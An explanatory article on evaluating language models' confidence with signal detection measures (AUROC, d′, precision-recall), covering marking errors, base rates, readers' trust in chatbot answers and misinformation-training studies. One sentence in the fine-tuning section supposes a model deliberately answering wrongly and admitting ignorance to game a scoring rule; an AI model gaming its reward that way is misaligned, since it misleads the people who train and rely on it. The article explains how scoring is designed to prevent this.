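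### Why a higher temperature can raise AUROC

In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, from March 2026, Cacioli studied three of the same models on the same two sets of questions. AUROC rose with temperature in all six combinations of model and question set, while accuracy fell. When the temperature went from 0.1 to 2.0, Llama-3-Base's AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 0.751 to 0.857 and its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 33.6%.

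Temperature only changes how the model picks words, so raising it did not add to the model's knowledge. Cacioli explains that a higher temperature spreads out the log-probabilities, so those of right and wrong answers overlap less. One likely reason is that a model at a high temperature sometimes picks an improbable word, which can turn a right answer into a wrong one. The improbable word also lowers the confidence score, so the new error is easy to detect.

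Suppose a model gets 60 questions right and 40 wrong, with an AUROC of 0.75. Raising the temperature then makes 25 of the right answers wrong, and all 25 get lower confidence than any answer that is still right. If the remaining right answers still rank above the 40 old errors 75% of the time, AUROC rises to (40 × 0.75 + 25 × 1) ÷ 65, or about 0.85, while accuracy drops to 35%. These figures are close to Llama-3-Base's, although the model in the example has only added low-confidence mistakes to the ones it was already making.

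The March study used the automatic marker that Cacioli later found to be faulty. A hand check of 1,200 marks had already shown that the marker missed 30.1% of right answers. He argued that this would not affect comparisons between temperatures, because the same questions produce the same wordy answers at every temperature. But the study also concludes that temperature changes the answers.

With the corrected marks, accuracy still fell as the temperature rose. But Cacioli's information measure hardly changed between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0 for three of the four models. Only Llama-3-Base's confidence became much more informative. This makes the rise in the earlier result less certain for the other three models, but doesn't refute it, because this test used a different measure and a narrower range of temperatures.

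Ties may also have affected the March figures. Mistral's AUROC on TriviaQA at a temperature of 1 was 0.713 in that study and 0.855 in the uncorrected version of the later study, which reused the same answers. The March study grouped confidence scores into 20 bands of equal width. If most answers at a low temperature fall into one band, they count as tied and move AUROC towards 0.5. However, Cacioli reports that AUROC was robust to a different way of drawing the bands, so the gap between the two studies remains unexplained.

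### Ten models in six languages

The two measures can also disagree about which set of questions a model handles best. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* gives average results for ten open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, that answered questions in six languages and then rated their own answers.

| Questions | Accuracy | AUROC |
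|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 31.6% | 0.822 |
| LSQA, about the history, geography and culture of particular language communities | 51.1% | 0.799 |
| MMMLU, multiple choice on academic subjects | 52.3% | 0.691 |

The models were least accurate on TriviaQA, where their confidence discriminated best. This doesn't show that low accuracy causes good discrimination, because the question sets also differ in content and format. Multiple-choice questions produce many more lucky guesses than open ones, and confidence can't identify those guesses.

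On TriviaQA, accuracy and AUROC were both highest when the question and the requested answer were in English, and both lowest when neither was. On LSQA, the two measures were highest under different conditions. Accuracy was highest, at 60.8%, when the question and answer were in the language of the community the question was about. AUROC was highest when they shared some other language, although that condition's lead shrank to less than 0.01 when the results were averaged another way.

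The ten models' ranking by discrimination was more stable than their ranking by accuracy. When the researchers switched everything from English to another language, six pairs of models clearly swapped places on accuracy and none did on AUROC. This may be partly because fewer pairs differed clearly on AUROC to begin with.

### Training a model to know what it knows

If accuracy and discrimination are separate abilities, it should be possible to improve one without the other. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* describes an attempt to do this. The researchers asked a model a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, whether it knew the answer. They scored each pair of replies:

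- 2 points if the answer was right and the model claimed to know it
- 1 point if the answer was right but the model claimed not to know it
- 1 point if the answer was wrong and the model claimed not to know it
- 0 points if the answer was wrong but the model claimed to know it

Right answers earn points so that a model can't get full marks by always answering wrongly on purpose and admitting ignorance. In each round of training, the researchers made many copies of the model with small random changes and moved the model towards the copies that scored best.

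The table compares two of the trained models with three commercial ones on TriviaQA. The middle columns are the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, calculated from other rates in the paper.

| Model | Accuracy | Claimed to know when right | Claimed to know when wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, before training | 43% | 58% | 50% | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, after training | 42% | 58% | 23% | 0.93 |
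| Qwen2.5 3B, before training | 36% | 23% | 15% | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, after training | 51% | 71% | 31% | 1.02 |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 95% | 77% | 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 84% | 53% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 97% | 88% | 0.68 |

The smallest model is the clearest case, because its accuracy fell slightly while it became less than half as likely to claim knowledge it didn't have. The AUROC of its confidence reached about 0.75, as it did for the two larger Qwen models. The other four open models in the study also became more accurate, though Llama3.2 3B gained only two percentage points.

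A further experiment separated the two abilities more deliberately. The researchers taught the smallest model facts about invented events, which raised its accuracy on questions about them from 1% to 52% but left its d′ at about 0.2. They then trained its self-knowledge using only real trivia. Its d′ on the invented events rose to 0.65, while its accuracy barely changed, at 51%.

### Frontier models

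The commercial models in the table were far more accurate than the trained 3B model, but none had a higher d′. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost the same accuracy, but Gemini claimed to know the answer to 88% of the questions it got wrong, compared with 53% for Claude. GPT 5.2 and Claude had nearly equal d′ values, even though the gap between hit rate and false-alarm rate was 18 percentage points for GPT 5.2 and 32 for Claude. As in the earlier discussion of thresholds, the d′ calculation attributes most of that difference to GPT 5.2's lower threshold for claiming knowledge.

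*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) covers 33 frontier models on up to 1,500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. Newer and larger models did not always discriminate better. Claude Opus 4.6 had an AUROC of 0.806, and its successor, Opus 4.7, had 0.792. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, had 0.767, while the larger and slightly older Opus 4.1 had 0.708. Results also varied by subject. Haiku 4.5 had a higher AUROC than Opus 4.6 on the humanities (0.793 to 0.704) but a lower one on the social sciences (0.727 to 0.873).

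Many of these differences may be noise. If a model answers 90% of 1,500 questions correctly, it makes only 150 errors, and the 95% margin of error on its AUROC is about ±0.03. If the questions are split across six subjects, each subject has about 25 errors and a margin of nearly ±0.1.

In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) tested 20 frontier models on 524 items and found that their ranks by accuracy and by metacognitive sensitivity were "largely inverted". This is the strongest claim that the two measures conflict on leading models. It needs checking because Cacioli reported the same inversion in early versions of his study of four models, and it weakened or disappeared once he corrected the marks.

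### Each model is tested on its own errors

Even with perfect marking, Type 2 AUROC is a flawed way to compare models. It measures how well each model's confidence separates its own right answers from its own errors, so two models that answer the same questions are still tested on different classes of claims.

Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right. Of its 50 errors, 30 are on subjects it has no information on, and 20 are near misses, such as naming the wrong one of two similar battles. Its confidence separates right answers from the first 30 errors with an AUROC of 0.95, and from the near misses with an AUROC of 0.65. Its overall AUROC is (30 × 0.95 + 20 × 0.65) ÷ 50 = 0.83.

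The model then learns enough to answer 25 of the 30 questions about unfamiliar subjects correctly, with the same spread of confidence as its other right answers. Its accuracy rises to 75%, but its AUROC falls to (5 × 0.95 + 20 × 0.65) ÷ 25 = 0.71. The AUROC falls because the model no longer makes most of its easily detected errors, even though the remaining errors are no harder to detect than before.

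An earlier version of Cacioli's study raised this as a possible reason for the inverse relationship between accuracy and discrimination. He now considers the explanation unnecessary, because most of that relationship disappeared with the faulty marks. But it could still explain part of both the gap between Gemma-2 and Llama-3-Base and the modest d′ values of the commercial models, which had relatively few errors left on TriviaQA. The questions can also differ between models. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* covers only 1,346 of the 1,500 questions for Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the researchers excluded replies that their software couldn't read properly.

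### Putting models on the same test

A tester can avoid the problem by giving every model the same claims to judge, which turns the comparison into a Type 1 test. In a similar test in Cacioli's March study, three models chose between four possible answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions. Llama-3-Instruct chose correctly 97.5% of the time, Mistral 94.5% and Llama-3-Base 80.4%. The models ranked in the same order for accuracy on open questions, but Llama-3-Base, which came last, had the best Type 2 AUROC. The wrong options were too easy to rule out for a precise comparison, and Cacioli recommends making them harder, so that models choose correctly 70% to 85% of the time.

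The source of the false claims still matters. Cacioli also compared the probability each model assigned to the reference answers with the probability it assigned to its own wrong answers. In most cases the two hardly differed, with a dₐ close to 0. When he replaced the model's own errors with wrong answers chosen at random, dₐ rose to between 1.7 and 3.4. A model assigns a high probability to the wording of its own errors, which makes them hard to reject with this kind of score. A test that takes all its false claims from one model's errors may therefore put that model at a disadvantage. Mixing errors from several models would spread the disadvantage more evenly.

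A Type 1 test does not measure whether a model can detect errors in its own answers. To study that ability, a tester can hold the answers fixed and change only how the model checks them. The multilingual study did this by having each model rate the same answers with instructions in six languages. Average AUROC differed by at most 0.02 between the languages on each set of questions. Because the answers were identical, different errors can't explain this difference.

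Another option is to compare two models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong. Both models then have the same questions and the same base rate, although their wrong answers may differ. This comparison leaves out questions that only one model got right, so it doesn't show which model is more useful overall.

Comparing a model with itself before and after training also helps if its accuracy stays about the same, as it did for the smallest Qwen model. Cacioli argues that differences in accuracy matter less for the gain from discarding the least confident answers, because he measures this gain within each model. But less accurate models can improve more, so accuracy still has some effect.

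The best way to choose between models is usually to compare how many right and wrong answers each one gives on the same questions after withholding the answers it is unsure of. AA-Omniscience's net score works this way at one threshold. A model can't do better on this comparison by making extra errors that are easy to detect, although such errors can raise its AUROC.

### When the marks are wrong

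Measuring Type 2 discrimination requires knowing which answers are right. The automatic marker in Cacioli's study missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's, largely because it required a close match, which led it to reject answers given in full sentences.

His correction also accepts an answer if it contains the right words consecutively. This raised agreement with human markers from 76% to 86%. The results changed most for Mistral, the wordiest model. Its accuracy rose from 42.7% to 56.0%, its AUROC fell from 0.855 to 0.792, and it dropped from first to third in how informative its confidence was. Before the correction, the ranking of the four models by this measure was the exact reverse of their ranking by accuracy.

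How marking errors affect AUROC depends on whether they are related to the confidence score. Suppose a system gives 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones, and the marker marks 25 of the right ones as wrong.

- **Errors unrelated to the score.** The true AUROC is 0.80, and the marker picks the 25 answers at random. Confidence can't separate these from the other right answers, so the measured AUROC is (50 × 0.80 + 25 × 0.50) ÷ 75 = 0.70.
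- **Errors related to the score.** The confidence score reflects only how short an answer is. Half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones are long, so the true AUROC is 0.50. The marker rejects the 25 long right answers because of their length. The 25 short right answers now score above all 50 long answers and tie with the 25 short wrong ones, so the measured AUROC is (50 × 1 + 25 × 0.50) ÷ 75 = 0.83.

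Random errors make a good score look worse but can't make a useless one look good, whereas errors related to the score can. Related errors can also make a useless score look worse than chance. If the system were more confident in longer answers, the same 25 mistakes would produce an AUROC of 0.17.

This helps explain Cacioli's results. Correcting random marking errors should raise AUROC, and AUROC did rise slightly for the two Llama models and Gemma-2. Mistral's fell, which suggests the marker had tended to reject right answers that Mistral was less confident in.

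The corrected figures still contain errors. In a check of 630 answers from seven models, 18.4% of the answers that the new marker rejected were right, and this rate was 2.4 times as high for some models as for others. The AUROCs of Llama-3-Base and Gemma-2 differ by 0.087, which is larger than any change the correction made, so their order is probably right. The AUROCs of Llama-3-Base and Llama-3-Instruct differ by only 0.014, which is too little to be confident of their order.

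### Word overlap and answer length

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) shows how much a hallucination detector's measured performance can depend on how the answers are marked. Many earlier studies marked answers with ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares, in the same order, with the reference answer. The researchers re-marked the same answers with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The table shows AUROC for four detectors on Mistral's answers to NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions.

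| Detector | What it uses | Word-overlap marks | Model judge's marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| eRank | Patterns in the model's internal activity | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | How consistent that activity is across several answers | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | How improbable the model found its own words | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | How much the meanings of several answers differ | 0.836 | 0.729 |

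Semantic entropy went from last of these four to first. The paper describes perplexity's fall from 0.852 to 0.584 as a 45.9% drop, but that is the difference divided by the lower score. Relative to the original score, the drop is 31%. A useless detector scores 0.5, so it may be more informative that perplexity lost about three-quarters of its margin over chance.

Length is probably a large part of the explanation. Mistral's answers of more than 100 tokens (words or parts of words) always fell below the pass mark for word overlap, even when they were right. A detector that mostly responded to length would therefore have matched the marker's mistakes, and Eigenscore and eRank correlated strongly with the length of Mistral's answers, at 0.89 and 0.80. Perplexity's correlation with length was weaker, at −0.42, so length may not explain all of its fall. The effect varied between models. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct,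 perplexity scored about the same on NQ-Open with either marker, and higher on TriviaQA with the model judge.

Wrong answers also tended to be longer when the model judge marked them, so the link with length is not only a flaw in the marking. With the judge's marks and a few examples in the prompt, the average length of several answers to the same question was tested as a detector. Its AUROC for Mistral, averaged over three sets of questions, was 0.713, which beat perplexity, Eigenscore and eRank and came close to semantic entropy at 0.732. For Llama, average length scored 0.721, behind perplexity at 0.784 and semantic entropy at 0.773. Length is a useful baseline to report, because a detector that can't beat it has not been shown to detect anything about truth.

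A model judge can also be wrong. *The Illusion of Progress* compares the judge and word overlap with human markers on 200 of Mistral's answers, and reports agreement scores of 0.72 for the judge and 0.14 for word overlap. The researchers chose these answers partly because the two methods disagreed on many of them, so the scores don't show how often either method is wrong in general.

The judge in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, a different model, did much worse on multiple-choice answers. In a sample that people also marked, it accepted 66.0% of the answers, while the people accepted 37.9%. Its marks would also have hidden most of the accuracy gap between English and Hindi. Models scored 19.8 percentage points higher on questions in English than on the same questions in Hindi when the chosen option was marked by exact matching,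 but only 3.8 points higher when the judge marked the answers.

The same judge was too strict on open questions. It was strictest with the model its developers had built it from, accepting a share of that model's answers 20 percentage points lower than people did. A tester therefore needs to check a marker by hand on each kind of question and each model. For discrimination, the check should also cover confident and unconfident answers, because an overall error rate doesn't show whether the marker's mistakes are related to the confidence score.

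## What a score tells someone relying on one answer

Even with perfect marking, a discrimination score doesn't give the chance that a particular verdict is right. System B accepts 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. If 90 of 100 claims are true, it accepts 72 true claims and 2 false ones, so 97% of the claims it accepts are true. If only 10 of the 100 are true, it accepts 8 true claims and 18 false ones, so 31% of the claims it accepts are true. Discrimination is the same in both cases, so a user also needs to know the base rate, which is the share of all claims that are true.

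The calculation is simplest with odds:

odds that an accepted claim is true = odds before the verdict × (hit rate ÷ false-alarm rate).

For System B the ratio is 4, so an acceptance multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 4. A rejection divides those odds by 4, because B rejects 20% of true claims and 80% of false ones.

| Share of claims that are true | Chance that an accepted claim is true | Chance that a rejected claim is true |
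|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 3% |
| 50% | 80% | 20% |
| 90% | 97% | 69% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 96% |

Two systems can have the same difference between hit rate and false-alarm rate but very different ratios of one to the other. A system that accepts 62% of true claims and 2% of false ones has the same difference as B, 60 percentage points, but its ratio is 31. If 10% of claims are true, about 78% of the claims it accepts are true, compared with 31% for B. Someone who will act on accepted claims therefore learns more from the two rates than from the difference between them.

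The relevant base rate is the share of true claims among those the user brings to the system. An editor checking a careful reporter's draft might expect 95% of the claims to be true, while someone checking rumours from a group chat might expect 20%. A tester can't know each user's base rate, but can publish both of the system's rates so that users can combine them with their own estimates. Even a rough estimate is enough to tell whether the first or third row of the table is closer to the user's situation.

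The calibration of stated probabilities also depends on the base rate. Suppose a test has 1,000 true claims and 1,000 false ones, and a system gives a probability of 90% to 90 of the true claims and 10 of the false ones. It is perfectly calibrated at that level. In a class of 200 true claims and 1,800 false ones, a system that behaved at the same rates would give 90% to 18 true claims and 18 false ones, so only half of the claims it rated at 90% would be true. A conformal guarantee can fail for the same reason if the new questions come from a different mixture.

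### When a system rates its own answers

When a system answers questions rather than judging claims, the base rate is its accuracy, so discrimination can't replace accuracy as a measure. The results in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* let a reader calculate how often an answer was right when the model claimed to know it and when it claimed not to.

| Model | d′ | Right when it claimed to know | Right when it claimed not to know |
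|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, after training | 1.02 | 70% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.68 | 94% | 77% |

The small model's claims about its knowledge were more informative, but Gemini's answers were more likely to be right even when Gemini claimed not to know them. Someone with one trivia question and no time to check the answer is better off asking Gemini.

### Rare errors and the precision-recall curve

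The base rate causes the most trouble when the thing being detected is rare. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, trained detectors to find the exact point where a false passage begins in a language model's answer. The detectors read a model's internal activity and label each token. In the test set for SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, only 265 of 10,985 tokens (2.4%) began a false passage.

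One detector, built on the older language model BERT, had an AUROC of 0.895. If its scores followed two bell curves of equal width, one possible threshold would catch 81% of the starting points and wrongly flag 19% of the other tokens. That would be about 215 correct flags and 2,000 mistaken ones, so only about one flag in ten would be right.

The *precision-recall curve* shows this problem. *Precision* is the share of flagged tokens that begin a false passage. *Recall*, or hit rate, is the share of false passages whose first token the detector flags. The tester starts with a threshold so high that the detector flags only the token it scores as most suspicious, then lowers the threshold step by step and plots precision against recall. A perfect detector keeps a precision of 100% until it has flagged the start of every false passage, while one that flags tokens at random has a precision of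 about 2.4% at every level of recall.

The area under the curve is the average precision across all levels of recall. It was 0.362 for the BERT detector, against a chance level of 0.024. Gupta and Buscaldi point out that this is 15 times the chance level, but an average precision of 0.362 also means most flags would be wrong over much of the curve.

At the detector's actual operating point, precision was 0.54 and recall was 0.23, so it found about 61 of the 265 starting points and raised about 52 false alarms. Nearly half of its flags were mistakes, even though it falsely flagged only 0.5% of the 10,720 other tokens. These figures may slightly understate the detector's performance, since a flag that comes one token late counts as both a miss and a false alarm.

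AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve can also rank detectors differently. Precision, unlike AUROC, is most sensitive to the items with the highest scores. A simpler detector that looked at each token separately had a slightly higher AUROC than the BERT detector (0.900 versus 0.895) but a lower precision-recall area (0.330 versus 0.362). When Gupta and Buscaldi retrained the simpler detector on randomly chosen layers of the model, its AUROC fell to 0.854 while its precision-recall area rose to 0.380. Each result comes from a single training run, so the small differences may not hold up if the training is repeated.

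The precision-recall area also has a weakness, because it depends on how common the target is. The BERT detector was much worse at finding the tokens that continue a false passage, with an AUROC of 0.735, yet its precision-recall area for them was higher, at 0.446. These tokens make up 26.6% of the set, so flagging tokens at random would score 0.266. The area therefore predicts performance on a user's own material only if errors are about as common there as in the test.

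### Setting the threshold from the costs of error

How likely a claim has to be before someone acts on it depends on what they stand to gain or lose. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is true, *B* the gain from accepting it if it is true, and *C* the loss from accepting it if it is false. Ignoring the claim gains and loses nothing. The expected gain from accepting is

p × B − (1 − p) × C,

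which is above 0 when

p > C ÷ (C + B).

The threshold is 0.9 if the loss is nine times the gain, and 0.5 if they are equal. Some benchmarks use the same rule to penalize wrong answers, with their designers choosing the loss and the gain.

With a threshold of 0.9, System B's verdict should change the user's decision only at base rates between about 69% and 97%. An acceptance multiplies the odds by 4, and a probability of 0.9 is odds of 9 to 1, so the odds before the verdict have to be at least 2.25 to 1, which is a base rate of 69%. Below that, the user should ignore the claim even if B accepts it. Above about 97%, the user should accept the claim even if B rejects it. At a base rate of 50%, B's verdicts would be useless to this user, even though its discrimination is as good as at any other base rate.

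Checking the claim is often a third option. Suppose using a true claim gains 1 point, using a false one loses 9, and checking a claim loses 0.5 but always finds the truth. If *p* is the probability that the claim is true, checking is better than accepting when the expected loss from a false claim, (1 − *p*) × 9, is more than 0.5, or when *p* is below about 94%. Checking is better than ignoring the claim when *p* is above 50%. At a base rate of 90%, the user should accept the claims that B accepts, which are 97% likely to be true, and check the ones it rejects, which are 69% likely to be true. Because checking loses so little, B's verdicts are also useful at a base rate of 50%, where the user would check the claims B accepts (80% likely to be true) and ignore the rest (20%).

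### How well readers judge a model's answers

Few people make these calculations when they read a chatbot's reply. They usually see no score and have to judge from the text whether to believe it.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people do this. In the first experiment, 122 people in the United States each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' confidence, which they calculated from word probabilities and did not show to the participants.

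| Model | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models' confidence contained useful information that the explanations didn't convey. A tester who publishes only the figures in the middle column is describing information that readers never receive. People also greatly overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions.

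The gap in discrimination may be smaller than it looks because the printed formula gives no credit for ties, which are probably more common in people's estimates. The researchers chose questions to cover the range of model confidence fairly evenly, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. Readers may do better or worse on ordinary questions.

On multiple-choice questions, participants could also give their own answers after seeing the model's. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Most were not experts in the subjects, so they had little besides the explanation to judge by.

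In a second experiment, with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues used explanations of three lengths and varied whether they began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People trusted the confident wording more, as they should if it is accurate. They also trusted longer explanations more, although length didn't help them separate right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a phrase about certainty.

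The researchers assigned the wording regardless of the model's real confidence. To estimate the effect of wording that matches that confidence, they kept only the ratings where the two happened to match. People's calibration and discrimination both improved for all three models, though a gap remained. This suggests that part of the problem is how models write rather than how people read. But nobody in the experiment used a system whose wording consistently matched its confidence, and readers might learn to rely on such a system more.

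### When readers see a model's fact-checks

A model's verdicts can discriminate well between true and false claims without helping the people who read them. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which 2,159 participants in the United States saw 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, which had no access to current news.

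| ChatGPT's verdict | 20 true headlines | 20 false headlines |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3 | 0 |
| Unsure | 13 | 2 |
| False | 4 | 18 |

ChatGPT recognised 90% of the false headlines but confirmed only 15% of the true ones. Its verdicts were still very informative, because 13 of the 15 headlines it marked "unsure" were true. A reader who believed every headline that ChatGPT didn't call false would have believed 80% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones.

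ChatGPT's fact-checks didn't measurably improve readers' ability to tell true headlines from false ones. DeVerna and colleagues measured this ability, which they called discernment, as hit rate minus false-alarm rate. It was 4.5 percentage points lower among people who had to view the fact-checks than among people who saw none, a difference small enough to be chance. The fact-checks reduced belief by about 13 points in true headlines that ChatGPT had called false, and increased it by about 9 points in false headlines that ChatGPT was unsure about.

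Fact-checks written by people raised discernment by 18 points, mostly by increasing belief in true headlines. These fact-checks also gave a clear verdict and commented on the publisher's reputation, and the researchers collected the data about a year later, so comparing them with machine-written fact-checks doesn't isolate the effect of authorship.

The even mixture of true and false headlines also makes ChatGPT's "false" verdicts look more reliable than they would be where most headlines are true. In the experiment, 18 of the 22 headlines it called false were false. Suppose someone's news feed had 1,000 headlines, 900 of them true. If ChatGPT performed the same way, it would call 180 of the true headlines and 90 of the false ones false, so two-thirds of the headlines it called false would be true. This estimate is rough because the 20% error rate on true headlines comes from only four errors,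 and a current model with web search would probably confirm far more true headlines. But the same calculation applies to any fact-checker used where most claims are true.

### Whether training improves judgement or adds suspicion

People can also learn to judge claims better, and researchers testing such training face the same choice of measures as those testing AI systems. In the online game *Bad News*, players spend about 15 minutes acting as a fake-news producer and learn six manipulation techniques. *Go Viral!* is a shorter version about COVID-19. Early studies reported that players rated fake news as less reliable after playing, but some of these studies left ratings of true news out of their main analysis. Players who had become more suspicious of all news would also have rated fake news as less reliable.

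*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) used ROC curves to reanalyse data from five papers on the two games. In one trial of *Bad News* with 96 players, AUROC was 0.73 before the game and 0.75 afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper's measure of response bias, which runs from −1 (calling everything true) to 1 (calling everything false), rose from 0.07 to 0.24. It hardly changed among people who played Tetris instead.

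The pooled results pointed the same way. The table gives the average changes in standard deviations.

| | Players of the two games | Control groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (AUROC) | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.08, not significant |
| Tendency to call news false | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.41, significant |

In the largest trial, with 13,564 players, AUROC did improve, from 0.88 to 0.91. But the only two true items were that President Trump wanted to build a wall on the Mexican border and that Brexit would happen in 2019. Players were so sure of both that becoming more suspicious could hardly change their judgments, while the invented stories were obscure enough for players to change their minds. AUROC could therefore have risen because players became more suspicious of everything, even if they got no better at telling true items from false ones.

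Modirrousta-Galian and Higham also explain why comparing the changes in belief in true and fake news isn't enough. Suppose someone believes 95% of true stories and 50% of false ones, and how believable the stories seem to them follows two bell curves of equal width, one for true stories and one for false. If this person only becomes stricter about what to believe, the rates could fall to 90% and 36%. The difference between them would grow from 45 to 54 points with no gain in sensitivity. Being stricter improves this person's judgements if true and false stories are equally common and equally important, but leads to more mistakes if nine in ten stories are true.

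Their reanalysis doesn't prove that the games have no effect on discrimination. The 95% confidence interval for the difference from the control groups runs from about −0.2 to 0.4, and several trials used only two or three true items. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, pooled 33 experiments on games and videos with 37,025 participants and reached the opposite conclusion, finding better discrimination and no increase in bias. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, reads this as a direct rebuttal of the smaller analysis. The larger sample is a reason to favour the 2025 meta-analysis, although one of its researchers, Sander van der Linden, had also worked on the original studies. A larger sample also doesn't solve the problem of obviously true items if the added experiments used them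 too.

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tested a different kind of training. They analysed 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages to find which persuasion strategies misinformation uses, such as appeals to fear or authority, and which appear together. Their full briefing explained these patterns and included a reminder that persuasive language doesn't make a claim false. Raters then scored claims about recent events from 1 to 7 for believability.

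The raters were 749 adults in the United States and the language model GPT-4o-mini. The adults, divided among five briefings, each rated 7 true claims and 13 false ones. The researchers told the model to answer as 50 different people, using profiles based on real survey responses.

| Effect of the full briefing, compared with none | People | GPT-4o-mini as 50 people |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of true claims minus false ones | +0.23, not significant | +1.29 (from 0.77 to 2.06) |
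| AUROC | from 0.76 to 0.80 | from 0.68 to just over 0.81 |
| Average rating of true claims | unchanged | from 4.03 to 4.69 |
| Average rating of false claims | −0.23 | from 3.25 to 2.63 |

The effect on the simulated people was more than five times as large as the effect on real ones. All 50 profiles ran on GPT-4o-mini, so their agreement shows how consistently that model responded, not how 50 people would have responded. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also improved with the full briefing. With the reminder removed, it became worse at separating true claims from false ones on topics it had no facts about, because it lowered its ratings of true claims. The researchers found no such harm in people.

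The human results are modest but encouraging. The main measure showed no significant benefit, while the change in AUROC, a secondary measure, was barely significant (p = 0.047). The clearest gain was on claims people said were unfamiliar, where the difference between ratings of true and false claims grew by 0.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80). However, people reported their familiarity after the briefing, so the briefing could have affected their answers. A smaller share of people also completed the strategy briefings than the others (85% compared with 92%), so those who stayed may have been more motivated.

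Another limitation is that GPT-4o wrote all the false claims, while the researchers compiled the true ones from news outlets and official sources. The two sets were similar in length, but the briefing may partly have taught people to recognize how GPT-4o writes when it tries to persuade. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit may not extend to falsehoods written by people.

In a further test, GPT-4o-mini rated the believability of 2,000 false claims, some written with the help of the playbook. The full briefing lowered its average rating by 0.60 points. No people rated these claims, and the set contained no true ones, so the briefing may simply have made the model rate all claims lower, whether true or false.
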